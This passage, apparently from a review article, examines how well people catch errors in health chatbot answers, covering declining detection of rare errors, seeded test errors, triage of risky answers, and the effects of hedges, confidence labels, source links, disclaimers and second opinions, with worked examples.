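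*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the error rate of AI drafts, but the checker was another language model. It was given the drafts' error rate and had to check financial figures for three companies. It looked up more figures as the error rate rose, though not in the pattern the researchers had predicted.

The study also shows why checking less can be sensible. The researchers told the model that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error would waste ten hours. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600 minutes). A doctor who skims the drafts of a very accurate system may be making a similar judgement about time. The judgement goes wrong if the doctor overestimates the system's accuracy or forgets how much harm one error can do.

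It is reasonable to infer that people will catch a smaller share of a health chatbot's errors as the errors become rarer, because radiologists seem to show the same pattern. But nobody has measured the size of the effect for written advice.

### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose one system gives wrong answers 10% of the time and a better one 1% of the time. A checker reads 10,000 answers from each. The checker catches 60% of the first system's errors but 40% of the second's, and flags 5% of the right answers from each.

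| | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong answers caught | 600 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 400 | 60 |
| Right answers flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 7% |

The checker catches a smaller share of errors with the better system, but patients are safer because 60 wrong answers reach them instead of 400. Even if the checker caught none of the better system's errors, only 100 would reach patients.

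A smaller improvement in accuracy could make patients less safe. If the error rate fell from 10% to 8% and the checker's hit rate still dropped to 40%, 480 wrong answers would get past the checker, up from 400. With a 40% hit rate, the error rate has to fall below about 6.7% for patients to benefit. The kind of error matters too. If the better system has stopped making spelling mistakes but still misses emergencies, the 60 errors that pass could do more harm than most of the 400.

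#### Why checkers flag less

With the first system, more than half of the checker's flags are correct. With the second, the checker raises about 12 false alarms for every error caught. Each false alarm might mean rereading a record or rewriting a good draft, and after a week of this, many people would start to let doubtful answers through.

Up to a point, they would be right to. Signal detection theory gives a rule for the best threshold, where *p* is the error rate. The checker compares how typical an answer is of wrong answers with how typical it is of right ones, and flags it if the ratio is above:

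(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 0.09 when 10% of answers are wrong and 0.99 when 1% are. At the 10% error rate, the checker should flag an answer even if it looks 11 times as typical of right answers as of wrong ones. At 1%, they should flag it only if it looks at least about as typical of wrong answers as of right ones. But checkers see every false alarm and may never hear about a miss, so they are likely to become more reluctant to flag answers than they should be under this rule.

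The example assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, which means the checker's discrimination gets worse (d′ falls from about 1.9 to 1.4). Research on rare targets suggests that the checker's threshold for flagging an error would rise instead. If discrimination stayed the same and the hit rate fell to 40%, the false-alarm rate would drop to about 1.6%. The checker would then raise about 156 false alarms, and only 20% of the flags would be right, compared with 7% in the example.

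### Error rates in experiments and in use

Researchers usually plant many errors so that they have enough to measure detection. In Biro and colleagues' study of drafted replies, four of 18 drafts (22%) contained a serious error. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half the physicians received wrong advice in three of six cases (50%). A third of Denecke and Gabarron's conversations were inaccurate. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI feedback on teaching videos, planted errors made up about a quarter of what the experts checked. The experts caught 44% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct ratings.

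Nobody knows how often health chatbots make errors in ordinary use, and the rate depends on what counts as an error. When Bean and colleagues tested models without human users, the models failed to name a relevant condition in about 5% of cases but recommended the wrong level of care in about 44%. Some tools used for difficult tasks make errors as often as the answers used in experiments. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-written explanations for people with cancer, five of 25 explanations contained a critical error with one type of prompt and ten of 25 did with another. But the best medical tools in the NOHARM study made potentially severe errors in only 2.9% of cases, even though the study's cases were harder than most questions people ask.

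Experiments probably overstate the share of errors that people would catch when using an accurate tool. Participants see a mistake every few answers, which keeps them suspicious, and most sessions are too short for them to develop the trust that weeks of good answers would build. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed two-thirds of the serious errors, and they might miss even more if only one draft in 100 were flawed.

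Participants may also detect fewer errors in a study than they would at work, because they have less at stake and often can't phone the patient or ask a colleague. These differences could cancel out the effect of frequent errors.

Experiments also exaggerate how many wrong answers get through. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians let through about 15 flawed drafts for every 100 drafts they reviewed. If only 1% of drafts were flawed, at most one flawed draft per 100 could get through, even if nobody checked them.

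A more realistic test would plant errors slowly in real work, as Evans and colleagues did. This takes a long time because, at one planted error per 100 answers, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 answers before researchers had 50 errors to score.

### Ways to catch more rare errors

#### Seeded errors with feedback

Airport security already uses seeded errors. In many countries, software called Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard have to take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

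Becker and colleagues tested whether seeding also helps people find real targets. Students searched pictures for particular letters among similar ones. The researchers mixed in extra pictures that contained a target and gave feedback after each of these. In an experiment with 32 students, the hit rate for ordinary pictures rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms did not change significantly.

The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that the researchers seeded. In another experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When the extra pictures contained only one of these letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that seeding drew their attention to shapes resembling the seeded letter. If a hospital seeds only wrong doses, its doctors may get better at spotting wrong doses but not at noticing missing warnings. The hospital would have to seed omissions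 and undertriage as well.

Seeding can also make people more likely to judge any case as positive. In a field experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users of a medical labelling app classify images of blood cells as cancerous or not. One-third of the images were known cases, and users got feedback only on these. Among the rest, 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known cases from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer of the other cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar result from an earlier study, in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased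 false alarms.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding, or inserting known cases, did not improve the detection rate over having two people read each scan.

The main drawback of seeding is the extra time reviewers need. Becker and colleagues used one seeded picture for every three ordinary ones in the experiment where hits rose by 7.6 percentage points. If the same ratio and gain applied to the 10,000 answers with a 1% error rate, reviewers would have to read about 3,300 extra answers to catch about eight more errors. At two minutes each, that would take around 110 hours. Fewer seeded answers might be enough, since adding 100 wrong answers to every 1,000 real ones would raise the error rate that reviewers see from 1% to 10%.

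Seeding also needs software safeguards to stop a seeded draft from reaching a patient if a reviewer approves it. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, numbers and records for their inserted mammograms and keep the results out of the official system. They found this challenging, but they suggest that routine seeding could be a fairly unobtrusive way to measure performance. This may be the strongest argument for seeding in health care, because it measures reviewers' hit rate even if it doesn't improve it.

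Caruso and colleagues report that researchers have also made people more willing to flag targets by telling them they had missed more than they really had. A hospital could hardly use this method, because it would have to mislead its doctors.

#### Rotation and extra checkers

Supervisors can take turns to reduce tiredness. Mackworth found that people detected more signals when they worked for shorter periods or took breaks. A service with live supervision could change supervisors every half hour or so, but it would need more staff, and each new supervisor would have to catch up on the conversation. Mackworth's participants were watching a dial, so it is unclear how often people reviewing text need a break.

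Rotating reviewers won't make errors more common, so a reviewer who has just started a turn may still expect every answer to be right. Rotation might reduce complacency if reviewers only checked answers during their turn, since people in the flight simulation detected failures well when they had nothing else to do. But doctors then couldn't fit reviews between other tasks, and being able to do that is part of the appeal of drafting tools.

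Adding checkers can help or harm, depending on how a service combines their judgements. If three people each catch 40% of errors and the majority decides, they will catch only about 35%. Epping and colleagues found the same effect in data from students who classified blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and groups of seven deciding by majority missed more.

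If one flag is enough to hold an answer back, three independent checkers would catch 78% of errors. If each had a 5% false-alarm rate, they would also hold back 14% of correct answers. Real checkers would catch fewer than 78% of errors, because people who work under the same conditions tend to miss the same ones.

#### Closer review of risky answers

Sending only risky answers to closer review reduces the reading and makes errors more common among the answers the reviewer sees. Suppose software picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. The error rate among them is 6%, so a reviewer might stay alert enough to catch 60% of the errors. The reviewer would then catch 36 errors and 64 would pass, including the 40 that the software didn't pick out. If the reviewer read all 10,000 answers and caught 40% of the errors, 60 would pass. Reviewing only the selected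 answers therefore gives almost the same result with a tenth of the reading. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of the correct answers in both cases, about 43% of the flags would be right with selection, compared with 7% without it.

The reduction in human review depends on how well the software identifies risky answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

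People may also defer to the AI on the answers that need their judgement. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people judged questions on which a model had low confidence. When they saw the model's suggestions, they adopted a wrong one 61.0% of the time. The result was better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people checking factual claims saw only the evidence an AI had collected, not its verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had judged wrongly. A service could therefore show the reviewer the patient's message and the relevant guideline before the AI's draft.

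*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food benefits, points out that an AI that detects every error of the types it can recognize will still miss other types. Ordinary reviews can find these. A health service would likewise need to check some of the answers that its software rates as safe, but finding errors this way is slow. A random 500 of the other 9,000 answers would contain about two of the 40 hidden errors, and a checker who catches 40% of errors would find about one of them.

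## Signals in the answer that help readers judge it

A chatbot's answer may come with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a confidence score, a link or a disclaimer. Such a signal is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones, or the reverse, and if readers notice it and act on it. Most of the signals that researchers have tested on health answers changed how much people trusted the answers but did not make them better at telling wrong answers from right ones. First-person statements of uncertainty may be an exception, and links to sources helped with general knowledge questions.

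### What makes a signal informative

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a chatbot attaches a warning to some or all of them:

| Where the warning appears | Answers with the warning | Share of these that are wrong | Share of the rest that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 1,000 | 10% | – |
| On a random half | 500 | 10% | 10% |
| On 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones | 240 | 25% | 5% |

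An answer with the first warning or the random warning is still wrong 10% of the time, so neither warning helps readers judge it. The third warning is informative because it appears three times as often on wrong answers as on right ones. An answer with it is wrong one time in four, compared with about one time in 19 for an answer without it.

An informative warning still helps less if readers miss it. If only half of readers notice the third warning and reject the answer, and none have any other way to judge it, they will reject 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Their d′ would be about 0.76, compared with 1.10 if they all rejected every answer with the warning.

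A warning that could be attached to any answer, right or wrong, can still help if it makes people look something up, though the information then comes from what they find. This makes experiments on warnings harder to interpret, because people who become more accurate may have learned something from the warning or may just have been more careful.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how stated uncertainty affects people's answers to medical questions. The 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any resources they liked. For each question, most also saw an answer attributed to a fictional AI system but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023. Four of the eight AI answers were right.

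One group saw the answers without hedging. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). A fourth group had no AI. The rates below come from the researchers' estimates of how often each group reached the right answer. For the group without AI, "rejected" means people gave the opposite of the answer the AI would have given.

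| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 40.1% | 11.3% | 0.96 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 47.8% | 9.8% | 1.24 |
| No AI | 64.7% | 22.1% | 1.15 |

First-person hedges helped people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. They significantly raised overall accuracy, from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that was not significant.

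This is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, like the random warning in the example above. The comparison within each group fits this better, because hedges lowered people's trust in the particular answer without helping them judge it. With impersonal wording, people rejected 48.0% of wrong answers with a hedge and 32.8% of those without, but they also rejected 16.9% of right answers with a hedge and 5.2% of those without. Their d′ was about 0.9 for hedged answers and 1.2 for the rest. With first-person wording, it was about 1.3 for both.

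The first-person group's advantage must have come from something else. Perhaps seeing some hedges made people more careful with every answer. They reported searching the internet themselves more often when an answer was hedged (34.1% of the time, compared with 23.0%), and some said the hedges had prompted them to check. But the separate analysis of right and wrong AI answers was exploratory, and with about 100 people in each group, some of the difference could be due to chance.

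The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much well-placed hedges could help. If the impersonal hedges had appeared on every wrong answer and no right one, and people had reacted to them in the same way, people would have rejected 48.0% of the wrong answers and 5.2% of the right ones. Their d′ would have been about 1.6, well above the 0.96 they achieved when hedges were placed at random. They would still have accepted more than half of the wrong answers, though people might take hedges more seriously after learning that the hedges were reliable.

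#### Compared with no AI

People without AI were the most accurate group, at 74.2%, and took less time per question than people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. They searched the internet for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% for people who saw the unhedged answers. Seeing an AI answer largely replaced the search that would have shown whether the answer was wrong.

This system was wrong half the time, so the results don't mean that people should avoid AI. If people kept rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates, those who saw answers without hedges would do better than people without AI once the system was right more than about 75% of the time. First-person hedges would lower that threshold to about 58%.

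People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones). A company that uses first-person hedges might therefore lose users to a chatbot that sounds more certain but is no more accurate. Microsoft's design guidance includes first-person uncertainty as an example, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with a system's actual users.

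Small changes in wording can also greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", although most people would struggle to say how these phrases differ. A chatbot that switched between such phrases for variety would change how many people followed its advice.

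### Whether a hedge means anything

A chatbot is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. Calibration alone doesn't help readers pick out the wrong answers, because a chatbot that is right 80% of the time could say "80% sure" about everything and be perfectly calibrated. Its confidence also has to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

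Models may also use words such as "probably" inconsistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They asked each model the same question repeatedly and checked how often its other replies contradicted a given sentence. If a model wrote "I think the dose is 100 mg" and two of ten further replies contradicted this, its internal confidence in the sentence would be 80%. Averaging this figure over all the model's sentences with "I think", for example, gives the level of confidence that the phrase indicates for that model.

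The different hedges expressed nearly the same level of confidence. For GPT-5, the spread between them was about 16% of their average, so if its hedges stood for 80% confidence on average, most would fall between roughly 67% and 93%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread was 8%. The meanings also shifted between types of question. Someone who learned what GPT-5's hedges meant on one set of questions would be wrong by an average of 11 percentage points on similar questions and 26 points on a different set.

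Most models' phrases ranked in a fairly similar order across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader may therefore learn something from seeing a hedge, but probably not much from whether it is "likely" or "perhaps".

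Liu and Cohan mainly measured whether models were self-consistent, which doesn't establish that their answers were correct. A model that has learned an outdated vaccination schedule may give it every time without hedging. But Steyvers and colleagues' experiment showed that models' internal probabilities contain some useful information about their errors.

### Confidence labels

A company could show that information as a label instead of relying on the model's wording. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several such labels with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Most of the researchers worked at Meta at the time.

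Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The medical question was about the usual dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The correct version gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and the wrong one 500 mg. Some participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a text label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. Signs of both high and low confidence appeared with right and wrong answers.

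On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Ratings for correct and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. The label's effect did not differ significantly between correct and wrong answers, so it changed how much people trusted the answers without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

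A label that was always correct would have helped only a little. If the two effects add together, people would have rated correct answers with a high-confidence label about 0.3 points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, above wrong answers with a low-confidence label. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one would then have the higher rating about 59% of the time, up from about 55%, counting ties as half.

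These ratings may underestimate the effect labels could have in real use, because participants saw a single answer to someone else's question and could not learn whether the labels were reliable. The confidence indicator was also fairly small in some versions. But a difference of 0.15 points in ratings is too small to stop a person with high blood pressure who is about to take a tablet.

#### What people think "85%" means

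The researchers also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took a score of 85% to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

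These misunderstandings matter most when an answer is partly correct. Suppose an answer gives four correct facts about labetalol and a dangerous dose. A reader who thinks 85% is the share of correct statements might expect one minor mistake, while one who thinks the system has checked everything would expect none. A label worded "About 15 in 100 answers with this score are wrong" could prevent these misunderstandings, if the company had measured that rate.

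In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of checking an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the sources.

### Links to sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the best test of whether links help people reject wrong answers. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult general knowledge questions with an AI system's help. Half the system's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search for themselves.

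| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Links only | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

Without help, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, so d′ is negative. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young.

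Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations raise confidence. But with links alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. d′ rose by about 0.5, though people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

The links could help people judge the AI's answer because the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the answer was wrong. Links appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so people had to compare the page with the answer, or at least learn something from the page's title or address. Participants opened a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had them, and 45 participants wrote that they had departed from the AI's answer when the sources contradicted it.

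#### When the link doesn't support the claim

A link can also make a wrong answer more convincing to people who don't open it. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, participants rated how well it justified its answer at 2.81 out of 7 without links and 3.90 with them. Most didn't open a link, though a careful reader of the linked pages would have found evidence against the answer.

If a cited page doesn't address the claim, it doesn't help readers judge the claim but may still falsely reassure them. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose for a child and links to a reputable hospital's home page. Most readers will see the hospital's name and not open the link. Those who open it will find nothing that contradicts the dose, and may assume the right page is somewhere on the site. An invented reference, like some of those in the *BMJ Open* audit, is easier to catch if someone looks for it.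 In a preliminary study with 16 people, broken or irrelevant links lowered participants' confidence.

Showing the relevant sentence from the source beside the claim would save readers some of this work. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred this to a bare link. A chatbot could still quote a sentence about adult doses to support advice for a child, but a parent might notice the word "adult".

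#### Who opens the links

Many readers may not open the links a chatbot provides. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, gave 57 people a simulated conversation about coffee and heart health. The chatbot made a factual error in one of its three replies, and each reply had two links to pages with correct information. The participants then answered three questions on the topic, with a small bonus for correct answers. Two-thirds of them (38) opened no links.

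One study compared a friendly chatbot, which used emojis and humour, with a more scientific one, which quoted statistics. People went back to the source pages more often with the friendly chatbot. People with low health literacy opened fewer links than people with high health literacy when using the friendly chatbot, but more when using the scientific one. Those with low health literacy may have found the scientific chatbot's language hard to follow and looked for a clearer explanation.

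This pattern is weak evidence. Only 17 participants had low health literacy, and they were divided between two versions. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, so they could have produced most of the difference. The analysis also used a statistical model in which the variance in page views equals the average, but the average was 3.6 and the variance was about 58. This mismatch would make the results look far more significant than they were. Neither version significantly changed how many questions people answered correctly.

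One participant was satisfied because the chatbot had provided links, but added, "I did not double check it." Another used chatbots to get information in one place and would have used Google if they had wanted to visit other pages. People like this mainly treat a link as a sign of quality, whatever the linked page says.

The evidence that links help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones comes from general knowledge questions. The health experiments by Kim and colleagues and Degachi and colleagues included links in every AI answer, so they can't show what difference the links made. A medical page is also harder to use than a page giving the population of Brazil, because the reader may have to work out whether it applies to someone their age who takes another medicine.

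### Visible contradictions

Some answers contradict themselves. In the general knowledge experiment, one wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction, compared with none of the 12 for right answers.

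A contradiction is therefore informative, and participants seem to have used it. They were more accurate when the explanation for a wrong answer was inconsistent. However, the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, and all three came from different questions, which may have been easier.

A contradiction in an answer is much stronger evidence that the advice is wrong than consistency is that the advice is correct. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 25 of the wrong answers but none of the right ones contain a contradiction, then 75 of the 975 consistent answers are wrong. Discarding the contradictory answers therefore lowers the error rate only from 10% to 7.7%.

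Nobody seems to have tested this with health advice by comparing consistent and inconsistent versions of the same wrong answer. Lay users should easily notice some contradictions, like ChatGPT Health's in the respiratory failure case, but they need medical knowledge to notice others. For example, someone who doesn't know that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug would be unlikely to notice that an answer warns against anti-inflammatory drugs and then recommends ibuprofen.

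### Disclaimers

ChatGPT's disclaimer reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Similar notices are common on the other major chatbots. Such a notice appears with every answer, so it can at best remind people to be careful. Readers can't use it to identify which answers are wrong.

Even that effect may be small. In an online experiment in Germany, 508 adults read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first saw a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their rating of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum difference the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

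More than half of the participants failed a check on what they had been told about the data sources. Many had probably skimmed or forgotten the disclaimer. But inattention doesn't fully explain the results, because they were similar among participants who passed.

A general disclaimer did little to change trust in the experiment, but all the information in the conversation was correct, so lower credibility ratings would have been a mistake. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a disclaimer helps people reject false advice. The data are from October 2023, and people who have since seen the same notice hundreds of times may pay it even less attention.

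Disclaimers inside an answer can be just as uninformative. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the right and wrong doses of labetalol both came with the sentence "Consult a healthcare professional for personalized guidance." That is sensible advice in either case, but it would help readers judge the answer only if the chatbot gave it mainly when its answer was doubtful or the patient's situation was unusual, and said why.

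### Marks on parts of an answer

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. If a chatbot correctly explains a drug's purpose but the dose it gives is uncertain, marking the dose would be more helpful. One participant in the confidence interviews suggested putting the doubtful parts in bold.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the answer. Another saw the answer as a diagram, in which each argument for or against the main claim had its own score. The third saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability. A fourth group saw no scores.

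| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Opened a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 48.3% | 17.3% | 55.7% |
| One score | 44.9% | 23.4% | No significant change |
| Scored diagram | 48.1% | 18.0% | 31.8% |
| Shaded words | 42.7% | 11.4% | No significant change |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or discrimination. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Perhaps a few red words made the rest look safe. The single score and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but the diagram also made them less likely to open links or search the web. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram's scores as a substitute for checking.

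The scores may not have been informative enough to help. The researchers balanced the questions for correctness and level of uncertainty, but did not select answers with accurate scores. A word's probability is also a poor guide to medical risk. A model may give "doctor" a low probability because "physician" would fit equally well, and give a wrong dose a high probability.

People could also check carefully and still answer incorrectly. One participant reported verifying answers through web searches and being very confident, but got only half the questions right. This limits every signal that prompts people to check, because some readers can't find or understand the evidence that would settle the question.

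#### Telling readers what to check

Marks may work better if they explain the possible error. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lists the most doubtful claims in a long answer, describes how each might be wrong and suggests a way to check it. In their experiment, 18 people reviewed one text with the tool and another with simple labels that rated each sentence's support as low, medium or high. The texts were biographies and explanations of historical events or scientific topics, and participants could check only five items in each.

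Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error when they had the labels, compared with only 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in about 22 minutes compared with 29. Their final judgements of the items they checked were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not significant in such a small study.

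So U-Lens helped people find errors more than it helped them decide what was true. The explanations probably helped because they gave people a specific question to check. A parent who saw the explanation "This may be the adult dose" on a health answer would know what to look up, whereas one who saw a low-support label might only reread the whole sentence.

A drawback of the tool was that some participants paid less attention to the text it had not marked, and one admitted not reading it very carefully. This resembles the narrow benefit of seeding in Becker and colleagues' experiments. A health answer with three marked claims and one unmarked error could leave a reader worse off than an answer with no marks.

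#### Missing information has nothing to mark

All of these signals, such as hedges, source links and red shading, apply to claims in the answer, so they can't alert readers to a warning that was left out. An answer about a headache could have a high confidence score, working links and no shaded words, and still not say when to go to hospital.

To alert readers to omissions, a chatbot would have to state what it doesn't know or hasn't covered. It might say, "You haven't told me whether the headache came on suddenly, and that could change my advice." This warning would have helped the person in Bean and colleagues' experiment whom GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room. Readers could act on such a warning without medical training. It would be informative if it appeared mainly when a missing detail could change the advice. None of the experiments above tested one.

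### How the signals compare

Researchers have tested only some of these signals on health questions:

| Signal | Effect in experiments | Evidence in health |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | May improve discrimination, perhaps by making people more careful | One experiment, with hedges placed at random |
| Impersonal hedge | Mainly lowers trust in the hedged answer | Same experiment |
| High or low confidence label | Raises or lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike | One question about a drug dose |
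| One uncertainty score | No improvement in discrimination; lowers people's confidence in their own answers | One experiment |
| Scored diagram of the reasoning | No improvement in discrimination; reduces checking | Same experiment |
| Shaded words | Raises agreement with the AI; no significant improvement in discrimination | Same experiment |
| Links to relevant, accurate pages | Improves discrimination somewhat | Effect on discrimination untested |
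| Links that don't support the claim | May add credibility without helping readers check | Untested |
| Visible contradiction | Probably helps people reject wrong answers | Untested |
| General disclaimer | Little or no effect on trust | One experiment, with correct information only |
| Marked claims with reasons and suggested checks | Fewer wasted checks; no significant gain in correct judgements | Untested |
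| Statement of what the chatbot doesn't know | Untested | Untested |

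## Checking an answer against a second source

A reader who can't judge an answer may still be able to compare it with one from a web page, a second chatbot or a pharmacist. The comparison can reveal a mistake only if the second source doesn't make the same one. Many people never check a second source, and it is uncertain how much checking helps those who do. Combining different kinds of checker has given better results, but those results come from tests on written cases and medical records, not health conversations.

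### Why the second source has to fail differently

Suppose that two checkers each catch 60 of 100 wrong answers. What they catch together depends on how far their misses overlap:

| Of 100 wrong answers | Independent misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 36 | 60 |
| Only one catches | 48 | 0 |
| Neither catches | 16 | 40 |
| Caught by at least one | 84 | 60 |

If the two checkers' misses are independent, the second catches 60% of the 40 errors that the first missed, or 24 more, but if their misses are identical, it catches none of them. False alarms also add up, so two independent checkers who each flag 20% of right answers would together flag 36%. The pair would still separate wrong answers from right ones better than one checker, with a d′ of about 1.35 compared with 1.10.

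Checkers that work independently can still make the same mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a software engineering experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. Versions failed on the same test considerably more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for any program. Similarly, in breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI.

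There are still reasons to expect doctors and language models to make different mistakes. A doctor may be exhausted, or may suspect a disease because they saw it last week. A model may change its diagnosis when the same facts appear in a different order. In a comparison of physicians and models on 2,133 written cases, which Amoei and colleagues also cite, the models' errors were more like one another's than like the physicians'. This suggests a doctor is a better check on a model than a second model is.

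Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure the overlap before they adopt a model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases without AI, the model would diagnose the same cases, and experts would mark both. Their invented example has these results for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but both are wrong in 15. Amoei and colleagues correctly conclude that the hospital can't count on independence. However, the model is still right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, compared with about 88 if their errors were independent, so this much overlap makes the second opinion only slightly less useful.

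Settling disagreements is a bigger problem. In this example the clinician and the model disagree in at least 140 cases. A hospital that always sided with the model would correct 80 of the clinician's wrong diagnoses but overturn 60 right ones. Amoei and colleagues would send each disagreement to an independent second clinician.

Their test of independence may also be too demanding for most hospitals. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in the example, a doctor and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital could use a smaller audit to discover that a model's errors overlap heavily with its doctors' errors, but not to show that the errors are independent.

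Checkers can lose their independence if they see each other's work. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model repeated the physicians' diagnoses far more often when it was given them first. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's.

### Who checks a chatbot's answer

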